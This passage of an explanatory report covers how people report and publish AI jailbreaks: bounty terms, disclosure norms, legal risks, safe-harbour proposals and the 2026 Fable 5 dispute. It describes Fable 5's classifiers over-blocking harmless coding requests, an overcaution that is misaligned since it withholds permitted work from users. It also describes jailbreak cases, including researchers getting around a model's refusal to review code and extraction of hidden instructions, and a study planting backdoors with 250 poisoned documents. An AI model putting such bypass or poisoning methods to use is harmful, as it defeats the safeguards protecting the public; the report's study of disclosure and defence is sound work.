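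Other large developers pay nothing for jailbreaks. Google started a separate bounty for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections but covers attacks that change a victim's data or leak it without approval, so a prompt injection with one of those effects can presumably still qualify. A few months earlier, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) had listed "prompt attacks" among the abuse problems that Google accepted. It also found that Meta limited its bounty to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, takes reports of product flaws through HackerOne, but xAI asked people in its published security instructions to email its safety team about jailbreaks and prompt injections.

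People who find a flaw can also sell it to a third party. 0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, buys flaws in other companies' models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists a top price of $15,000 and some exclusions for particular models. For example, 0DIN does not pay for a jailbreak of IBM's Granite that only produces material about illegal drugs or material that violates copyright. A buyer like this could help someone who can't get a reply from the developer.

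| Route | Jailbreaks it takes | Highest payment | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal, biological | $35,000 | Application and non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal, biological | $50,000 | Application and non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's cyber channel | Cyber, on Claude Fable 5 | None | Open to anyone; publication after agreeing on timing |
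| Google's feedback buttons | Any | None | No confirmation of receipt |
| SpaceXAI's safety address | Any | None | Separate from the paid bounty |
| Meta's bounty | None | None | Security and privacy flaws only |
| 0DIN | Many, depending on the model | $15,000 | Sale to a third party |

OpenAI pays for reports of some prompt injections, though it keeps most jailbreaks out of its public bounties. In March 2026, it launched a Safety Bug Bounty that covers text from an attacker that takes over a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful (OpenAI, 2026). The attack has to work at least half the time. Jailbreaks that only produce rude language or easily found information don't qualify.

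Conventional bugs can still earn more than jailbreaks. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the new maximum applies to exceptional critical flaws in OpenAI's software. That is more than three times the top reward for a universal biological jailbreak. OpenAI also topped up bounties awarded in the 30 days before the announcement, but Hacktron's $6,500 award in September came too early to qualify.

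### What it is like to report a jailbreak

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a report with screenshots of its model giving clear, step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. On its safety page, xAI's *Trust & Safety*, the company promises to take every report seriously. SpaceXAI may have read his message and acted on it, but he had no way to know.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the reporting tools inside Google's products. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but Google doesn't confirm that it received the complaint. Google also has a form for unlawful content, where it warns that it may take no action. Both tools are for complaints about a particular answer, with no place to explain the jailbreak that produced it. They might work for a user who stumbles on an offensive reply, but they are a poor way to report a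 method that could produce hundreds of dangerous ones.

Good contacts at a company help only up to a point. Gleave says that companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but argue about how severe a flaw is and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. An amateur who gets no reply may feel personally snubbed, but even professional testers struggle to find out what a company plans to do.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. If a company confirms in writing that a dangerous flaw exists and someone later suffers harm, the victim's lawyers can use that record to argue that the company was negligent. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's support in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited it. OpenAI later softened that position. This is evidence of a motive, but it doesn't establish why any particular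 report went unanswered, and an understaffed safety team is at least as likely an explanation.

The same essay overstates one problem when it says that a researcher outside the bounties, or unwilling to accept their terms, has nowhere safe to send a biological jailbreak. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for universal jailbreaks of this kind, and Anthropic's public security policy gives an email address for other jailbreaks. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) also asked for reports of biological jailbreaks that people had seen on social media. Anthropic's description of the form mentions no payment or timetable, so an outsider who submits a report may wait a long time without learning what became of it.

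All this is weak evidence of how companies usually respond. Barton-Cooper describes one report to one company, and people who get a quick fix have less reason to write an essay about it. Companies could settle the question by publishing how many jailbreak reports they receive and how long they take to answer.

### Why jailbreaks fall outside security programmes

Google has explained in the most detail why it excludes jailbreaks from its AI bug bounties. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons: a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, it's hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, and a model may have an infinite number of them. It also acknowledges that jailbreaks do real harm and that researchers kept asking Google to include them.

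The argument about the user's own session holds when a chatbot insults the person who jailbroke it, but not when it helps someone build a weapon, because the victims may never have used the chatbot. A security team that looks only for harm to its customers would miss those victims.

Duplicates complicate bounties because a company such as Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. Two jailbreaks can have different wording but exploit the same weakness, or look alike but need separate fixes. A company that expects endless variations might also spend a lot of money without making the model much safer. Anthropic and OpenAI reduced these problems by paying only for universal jailbreaks and testing each one on a set list of questions. They still have to judge what counts as new, but their programmes show that a company can run a bounty for at least the most dangerous jailbreaks. Neither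 difficulty prevents a company from reading reports it doesn't pay for.

Flaws can also be hard to reproduce. Brown and Jaycox write that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so even a clear video may not be enough. Staff who can't repeat the result don't know whether the report is wrong, they are making a mistake, or the attack works once in a hundred attempts. OpenAI's 50% threshold for prompt injections gives its staff a clear test, but it excludes attacks that work only one time in ten, which may still be useful to an attacker who can try them on thousands of people.

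Other companies emphasise that a jailbreak has no simple repair. OpenAI told bounty hunters in its security bounty rules that model safety problems were not separate bugs it could fix directly, and sent them to a different form. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features", which need protection against large-scale misuse but often shouldn't be switched off. This is a fair point, and Willison thought many of the agent flaws in Rehberger's series persisted for the same reason. Still, a partial fix can be worth having. OpenAI blocked the particular attacks that the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.6, although the institute expected to find more.

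Companies outside the small group of model developers often give simpler reasons for excluding flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* covers policies in which eight companies excluded AI flaws with no clear impact, and seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model. These rules keep out trivial reports, but they also let the company decide which flaws are trivial, sometimes with no way for the finder to challenge the decision.

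### Why companies want silence

While a jailbreak still works, the companies have a strong case for keeping it secret. A finder who posts a universal biological jailbreak gives it to everyone, including the few people who would use it to hurt others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, although they want much narrower non-disclosure agreements. The companies also have good reason to protect their test questions and the details of their filters. The questions would show an attacker which information the company considers most dangerous, and the filter details could help the attacker avoid detection.

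A company's case for secrecy is weaker after it fixes the flaw. A small change to the wording might get the jailbreak working again, so the company can reasonably ask the finder not to publish the exact prompt. But that risk doesn't explain why the finder should need permission to say, for example, that they found a universal jailbreak in March and the company blocked it in April. Customers and governments could use such statements to learn how often safeguards fail and how quickly developers respond. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a commercial reason to keep the failures quiet.

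Non-disclosure agreements can also keep a warning from reaching other companies. The jailbreaks that Kuzsmar and Liddle reported in 2025 worked on many services, and CERT/CC alerted most of the companies before it published. Under the biology bounties, it isn't clear that a finder may tell a second developer about a jailbreak that affects both. By contrast, for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers to send separate reports to every affected AI company.

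For those ordinary flaws, the companies come much closer to coordinated disclosure. Google requires researchers to give it time to fix a flaw before it pays them, but Brown and Jaycox say that it doesn't try to control what researchers publish afterwards. Their slogan is "we buy bugs, not silence". However, Google doesn't buy jailbreaks, so this policy doesn't help the people who find them.

Anthropic also says in its security policy that it supports researchers' right to publish. It asks them to wait for written confirmation before revealing even that a flaw exists. The policy sets no deadline of its own for that confirmation, though it refers researchers to HackerOne's general guidelines. Starting in January 2027, Anthropic plans to set a 30-day deadline when it finds a serious flaw in someone else's software. A researcher who applied the same deadline to Anthropic and published without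 confirmation could break its rules.

Strict terms may drive away some of the people companies most want to hear from. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe largely critical reactions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty on the discussion site Hacker News. One commenter wrote that the subject was well within their interests but that a non-disclosure agreement was "a lot to ask". A few comments can't show how many skilled people stayed away, but those who did can still post on X, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers choose to do. Anthropic has warned that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, some finders might sell to criminals. Higher rewards reduce that temptation, but they do little for someone who mainly wants credit.

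### How laboratories publish their own findings

AI laboratories also have to decide what to publish when they discover something dangerous themselves. The best-known early case is OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a text-writing model. The case involved releasing a model rather than attacking one, but it raised the same question of whether to publish information that nobody can take back. In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version and withheld the largest because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

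Outsiders faced the same decision during those nine months. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, tried to build his own version of the full model and planned to release it, but changed his mind after discussing the risks with OpenAI and others. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published a replica, arguing that many people could do the same. OpenAI's delay gave people time to study the smaller models, but it couldn't keep the capability secret for long. An embargo on a jailbreak has the same weakness if others can easily find it.

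In April 2024, Anthropic published *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a paper describing an attack that worked on models from several companies, including its own. It first briefed other developers and academic researchers privately, and added some protections to its own service. Anthropic explained that the attack was simple, that others would probably discover it soon, and that wider knowledge would speed up work on a defence. It also judged that the models of the time were not capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, which is a weaker reason for openness now.

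This was close to coordinated disclosure, except that Anthropic published before anyone had a complete fix. It said it wanted developers and researchers to share such exploits openly, yet participants in its biology bounty can't do this without its permission. Part of the reason is that an attack on biological safeguards could do much more harm than a general jailbreak of a 2024 model. But Anthropic could also choose its own date, audience and level of detail in 2024, and it doesn't give bounty participants that choice.

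In October 2025 Anthropic published a data poisoning study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size* reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in every model the team tested. The largest model had more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest and was trained on far more text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

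The team chose a backdoor that only made the models produce gibberish. Because it trained its own models, it didn't have to leave false information on the public web, as Germain did with his hot-dog ranking. The largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the study did not show that the same number would work on those, or that it would produce more dangerous behaviour.

The team acknowledged that publication might encourage attackers, but decided to publish because it thought defenders would benefit more. An attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. The team also argued that attackers already struggle to get their documents into a developer's training data, and that knowing the exact number needed wouldn't solve that problem. Defenders, however, might not look for so few documents unless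 they knew that number was enough.

This reasoning is persuasive for poisoning but doesn't apply to most jailbreaks, because someone trying a jailbreak can see at once whether it works and try again if it doesn't. The study also had authors from three institutions, two of them outside the company, who could question the decision to publish. An independent researcher could more easily choose a harmless backdoor, as the study did, than arrange that kind of review.

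### What evaluators inside the companies may publish

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave a few outside organisations much deeper access and more freedom to publish than bounty participants have. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

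OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each examine an agreed part of OpenAI's work and publish independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. How independent they are will depend on what OpenAI treats as confidential and how long the delays last.

The outsider with the least access can thus face the strictest terms. A METR evaluator working inside Anthropic can publish a critical report after redactions, whereas a hobbyist in the company's biology bounty can't mention a jailbreak that has already been fixed. Companies know the evaluators and can hold a handful of organisations to detailed agreements, which would be harder with hundreds of strangers. But the redactions and the bounty agreements protect the same sort of secrets, so a company that can remove the dangerous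 parts of an evaluator's report could do the same with a bounty participant's one-page summary.

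## What legal risks does a publisher run?

Unlike METR's evaluators, who have a company's permission to test its models, someone who jailbreaks a chatbot at home has usually agreed to terms that forbid it. The most likely penalty is losing the account. A lawsuit or prosecution over a simple jailbreak seems much less likely, but the law is unclear enough to worry a person who can't afford a lawyer. These risks come from testing, so they apply even to a researcher who never publishes. Publishing adds risks mainly for people who signed a confidentiality agreement, used an employer's secrets or posted material that is itself illegal.

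### Losing the account

Most large AI companies reserve the right to close the account of anyone who gets around a model's safeguards. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended people doing research in the public interest. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't judge how many cases there were or whether the companies had good reasons. They found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they compared.

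In one public case, the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, showed that Midjourney's image generator would produce close copies of copyrighted pictures. Midjourney banned him, then banned the two accounts he opened to finish the project, and kept his subscription fees. It also added a warning to its terms that users who tried to infringe copyright could face legal action or a permanent ban.

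A ban can disrupt more than one project, because a researcher may need the same account for other work. Longpre and colleagues heard from researchers who chose milder attacks to avoid trouble, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many also preferred Meta's open-weight Llama models, which they could test on their own computers without risking an account. If this pattern is common, the hosted models that most people use get less outside testing than they should. The evidence comes from informal conversations with people who did the research anyway, so it can't show how many others gave up.

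### When is a prompt hacking?

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It criminalises accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has, and it lets some victims sue for damages. Congress wrote it with break-ins in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to a person who logs in with their own password and types an unusual request.

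The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for his job. The court ruled that he had not broken the law, because a person exceeds their access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by misusing the parts they may enter. This probably helps someone who only gets a chatbot to give a forbidden answer. It helps much less if the attack exposes another customer's files or, as in Hacktron's case, a company's internal code. OpenAI paid Hacktron, but another company might have taken legal action.

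In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy covers people who test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to make systems safer. According to Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*, the policy put in writing a position the department had long held informally.

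The policy offers limited protection. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that it doesn't affect civil claims, so a company can still sue. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer-crime laws, and a later administration could withdraw it.

It is also unclear how much AI research the policy covers, since the definition depends on a "security flaw or vulnerability". A prompt injection that leaks a user's email easily fits that definition, but a jailbreak that produces racist jokes or a recipe for poison may not. HackerOne pressed the department for guidance on this, and the company's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

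Companies have already described prompting as hacking in legal disputes. In February 2024 OpenAI accused the *New York Times* of hacking ChatGPT to get evidence for its copyright lawsuit. A year later the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that it had used prompt injection to extract the hidden instructions that guide OpenEvidence's model. Both disputes were between businesses with money at stake, so they are weak evidence that a company would sue a hobbyist. But even without a lawsuit, a hobbyist who received a letter making the same accusation would have to find a lawyer to answer it.

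### The copyright exemption that the US refused

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, forbids people to bypass a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions. An existing one lets researchers look for security flaws in software on devices they have lawfully acquired, which is useful to someone who studies a coding tool on their own laptop.

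In the round that ended in October 2024, a group of academics and an industry body called the Hacking Policy Council asked for a similar exemption for research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. They wanted it to cover bias, harmful answers and other problems that might not count as security flaws. Opponents included the organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They feared such a broad exemption would encourage piracy.

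The request failed, mostly because officials thought that researchers didn't need it. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the real obstacle was that companies control their own hosted models and can shut out anyone they like. An exemption from copyright law wouldn't change that. The office also doubted that the research broke section 1201 at all, and went through the barriers that the researchers had described:

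- **Accounts.** A researcher who opens a new account after a ban may be breaking the company's terms. But they are still logging in with a valid password, and most courts that have considered the question don't treat that as bypassing a lock.
- **Rate limits.** These restrict how quickly a user can send requests. A researcher who slows down to stay under the limit is complying with it.
- **Safeguards.** A lock requires a key of some kind, whereas an almost endless variety of prompts will get an answer from a chatbot. The system also seems to process a jailbreak in the same way as any other prompt.

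The office found that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright. It worried that an exemption could cause harm by implying that anyone it didn't cover was breaking the law. But it said it would have had serious reservations about an exemption meant for use on other people's servers, where the owner pays for the computing.

NTIA (2024), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, supported the request. It agreed that new accounts and rate limits fell outside section 1201, but did not agree that all jailbreaks did. NTIA argued that if a model has been trained to keep its hidden instructions secret, a prompt that extracts them bypasses a digital lock. Extracting hidden instructions is therefore riskier than getting a model to write something offensive, at least under copyright law.

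The refusal was better for researchers than the headlines suggested. A Copyright Office official told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a judgement on the merits of the research (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The office had also found no sign that AI companies were using section 1201 to deter this kind of testing. Courts don't have to follow the office's reading of the law, but a researcher sued by a company could cite it. The next round of rulemaking is under way, and the office published its notice of proposed rules on 28 October 2026.

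The exemptions cover only the person who bypasses a lock. A separate part of section 1201 forbids distributing tools for doing so. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order that barred the hacker magazine *2600* from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, even though the court accepted that computer code is a form of speech. If the Copyright Office is right that jailbreak prompts don't bypass a lock, publishing them shouldn't break this rule either. Someone who publishes a program for defeating a login system would face a greater legal risk.

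### What publishing adds

The most predictable risk is being sued for breach of contract. For example, a company could sue a participant in its biology bounty for breaking the non-disclosure agreement, even if the testing itself was legal.

Some content is illegal to make, and good intentions are usually no defence. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest example. Someone who gets an image generator to produce it may have committed a crime even without publishing it. In November 2025 the British government proposed to let authorised organisations test whether models can produce such material, which would help child-safety charities but not a hobbyist working alone. Researchers without such authorisation should not run these tests.

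In the United States it is a crime to spread instructions for making a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction intending that somebody use them for a violent crime, or to give them to a person one knows is planning one. A researcher who posts a screenshot to embarrass an AI company has neither that intention nor that knowledge. In Britain it can be an offence just to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Research might be one, but the researcher would have to argue that to the police or a court. Blacking out the dangerous parts of an answer, as Barton-Cooper did, therefore makes legal sense and is safer for the public.

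### How a court took an exploit offline

A case about iPhones shows how quickly a judge can remove a publication. On 18 June 2026 the Spanish security company Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an exploit that gives someone holding an older iPhone control over how it starts up. The flaw is in code that Apple built permanently into the chip, so no update can repair it. Paradigm Shift said it had coordinated publication with Apple.

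The objection came from another company, Magnet Forensics, which sells tools that police use to unlock phones. An unpatched flaw is worth much more to such a business while it stays secret. According to the complaint, quoted in 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade* (2026), an engineer named Mario Del Gaudio worked on the same exploit at Magnet until November 2024 and later became affiliated with Paradigm Shift. Magnet says Paradigm Shift ignored several demands to take the material down. On 7 July, Magnet sued Del Gaudio and Paradigm Shift in Atlanta for misusing its trade secrets.

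Two weeks later Judge Victoria Calvert ordered Paradigm Shift to remove the blog post, the proof of concept and related materials. Cult of Mac's *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* reports that she refused to let Magnet search the defendants' computers and accounts straight away. She also noted that Del Gaudio might have rebuilt the exploit from memory without copying any files. She issued the emergency order before any trial, so it doesn't settle whether Magnet's account is true.

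The judge ordered the removal because of Magnet's claim about who owned the knowledge, not because the exploit endangered iPhone owners. The claim would have been much the same if the exploit had been harmless, and coordinating with the maker of the flawed product gave Paradigm Shift no protection against it. The order also did not make the phones any safer, because the exploit had been public for 33 days and anyone who wanted a copy had probably saved one.

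Most independent AI researchers have little to fear from trade-secret lawsuits. American law allows people to discover a trade secret for themselves or to work it out from a product they lawfully have. The danger is greater for those who used to work at an AI company, tested a model under contract or received confidential material through a private bounty. They should keep dated notes that show where each finding came from.

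### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 also forbids unauthorised access, and Parliament passed it without a defence for researchers who act in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on one for people who find and report security flaws. As with the American policy, it isn't obvious that such a defence would protect someone who gets harmful answers from a chatbot.

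Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, studied how these laws affect people in practice. They spoke to 36 researchers who had faced legal risks in Britain or the United States. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades, which shows that the problem is much older than chatbots. Park and Thomas conclude that both countries' computer-crime laws fail to separate malicious hacking from good-faith testing. Because they chose people who had already run into legal risks, the study can't be used to estimate how likely a newcomer is to run into trouble.

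In the European Union, a publisher's legal risk depends on the country. EU law requires every member state to punish illegal access to computers. The NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law of 2022, requires each state to appoint a coordinator for reports of flaws, but it only encourages states not to prosecute researchers. In 2023, Belgium began protecting people who look for flaws without the owner's permission, provided they do no more than necessary, report promptly, and get the national cybersecurity centre's consent before they publish. Portugal adopted a similar exemption in December 2025. Germany's justice ministry drafted one in 2024, but the government collapsed before parliament could pass it.

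The Belgian approach is attractive to amateurs because it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the company under test. However, an official decides when the public hears about the flaw, which someone like Rehberger might find hard to accept after months of silence from a vendor.

### The safe-harbour proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily promise two safe harbours, one legal and one technical, without waiting for legislators to act.

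Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201 and set aside the terms of service that forbid such testing. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would state that the researcher had acted in good faith. The company could no longer be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so someone who posts a jailbreak on launch day would not be protected.

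The technical safe harbour addresses account bans, because a promise not to sue does little for a researcher without an account. A company could let universities and non-profits vet researchers and give them access, or it could offer a transparent appeals process and restore the accounts of people it had banned unfairly.

A common fear is that these promises would protect abusers, since anyone caught asking a chatbot for help with a weapon could claim to be testing it. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, not on what they called themselves. A court or reviewer would examine the case afterwards and deny protection to someone who never reported the flaw or who used the answer to hurt people. The promises would also cover only the company's own claims, so prosecutors could still act.

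This works well for lawsuits, because a company can wait for the facts before deciding whether to sue. It works less well for bans, because a company that sees someone extracting dangerous instructions has to act at once and can't take the instructions back if the person turns out to be lying. Vetting people in advance would reduce that risk, but it would put amateurs at a disadvantage, as the restrictions on the Wittmann team's data probably do. The proposal would also make the vetting organisation responsible for any misuse by the people it approves, which gives a university little reason to vouch for a stranger. A fair appeals process would probably help amateurs more than vetting.

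### Who has adopted it

OpenAI acted first, widening its safe harbour after seeing an early draft of the proposal to include research on model flaws and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought it still unclear what that covered, and a hobbyist's work may not count as "academic".

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, the broadest attempt at a common standard. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. These commitments are close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but the announcement includes no comparable promise about account bans.

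The safe harbour binds only organisations that choose to adopt it, and only for AI systems they own or control. Suppose an online shop adopts it and runs a chatbot on another company's model. The shop can authorise a hobbyist to test the chatbot, but it can't promise that the model's developer won't object or that a prosecutor won't bring charges. CyberScoop reports that participating companies can show a banner on their HackerOne profile, so a researcher should look for one before testing. HackerOne lists Anthropic among its customers, but a company can use the platform without adopting the safe harbour.

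Who qualifies is also open to argument. HackerOne says in its guidance on safe harbours that research for the purpose of extortion is not in good faith, and advises people to ask about borderline cases before they start. A researcher who tells a company "fix this or I will publish on day 90" is following ordinary practice in software security, but probably loses the protection by demanding payment not to publish.

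*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that policymakers as well as developers create safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices and the safe harbours avoid "a liability gap". Such a law could restrain companies that would never offer this protection voluntarily. But the proposal is mainly about professional auditors with access to confidential information, and an amateur may find it hard to show compliance with standards written for professionals.

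## How is the danger of a jailbreak judged?

A researcher deciding whether to publish a jailbreak and a company deciding how fast to block it both need to estimate how much harm it could do. In June 2026 the AI industry had no agreed way to judge this. That month, a dispute over one jailbreak ended with Anthropic switching off its two newest models for every customer. The company then drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks, on which a jailbreak counts as more severe once somebody posts it.

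### Fable 5's first four days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners who defend software, and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. These were chiefly classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, and called this allowance a "safety margin".

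Pliny the Liberator soon announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. He posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said were the model's hidden instructions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company said that Pliny had got past the model's own refusals, but that the classifiers, which run separately, were still working. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The answers that weren't from Fable 5 may have come from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a request to Fable 5 looks sensitive.

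Researchers at Amazon had separately found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The policy institute CEPA notes that Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. The Amazon report was private, but the US government learned of it, and Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer. Moussouris describes the Amazon tests in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security. The researchers gave three Claude models some open-source code with publicly known flaws and some new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but they got it to repair the flaws. After several manual steps, they had scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

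On Friday, 12 June, government officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", according to a source at the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). After hours of calls, Anthropic received a letter at 5.21 p.m. from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that put both models under export controls. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everybody. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

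### What the government was afraid of

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger, so the government's reasons are known mainly from what officials and advisers told reporters. Fortune (2026) reports that officials thought the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full abilities of Mythos. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico report that officials believed they had "proof" that Amazon's findings raised national security concerns.

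David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, focused more on how Anthropic had responded. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that the first call included no details, only a demand to take Fable 5 down.

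Other reported reasons had less to do with the jailbreak. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an official who said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a worry that China might have got access to Mythos. Patching Fable 5 would have resolved neither concern, so outsiders can't tell how much the jailbreak influenced the decision.

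Politics may also have played a part. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its motives (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks rejected any link to an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### Could weaker models do the same?

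Anthropic's main defence was that the Amazon report contained nothing special. In the company's tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

Moussouris reached a similar conclusion from reading the report. She argued that finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders, and that the result was therefore not a bypass. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls and stating that other commercial and open models could reproduce the results. Their support is weaker evidence than it looks, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the report.

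The comparison with weaker models shows that this demonstration gave attackers little they didn't already have, but it doesn't show what else the same bypass could let them do. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, and a method that gets a model to work on easy flaws might also get it to work on hard ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Trying the bypass on flaws that weaker models can't find would be a more convincing test.

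The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would hurt defenders. Anthropic did block this particular technique, but she was right about the harm to defenders, since the new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In July she was still criticising "trigger-happy guardrails".

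Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is a testing centre within the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If CAISI's testers considered the old safeguards strong, it is harder to explain the order as a response to weak safeguards.

### What counts as a jailbreak?

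In its reply to Pliny, Anthropic used a stricter definition of "jailbreak" than usual: a jailbreak had to get past the safeguards and also produce an answer that gave meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. By the end of June, Anthropic had returned to a broader definition. It wrote that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were "minor" because they unblocked requests inside the safety margin but not the harmful behaviour the classifiers are meant to stop. Anthropic calls a jailbreak "narrow" if it unblocks only one specific behaviour.

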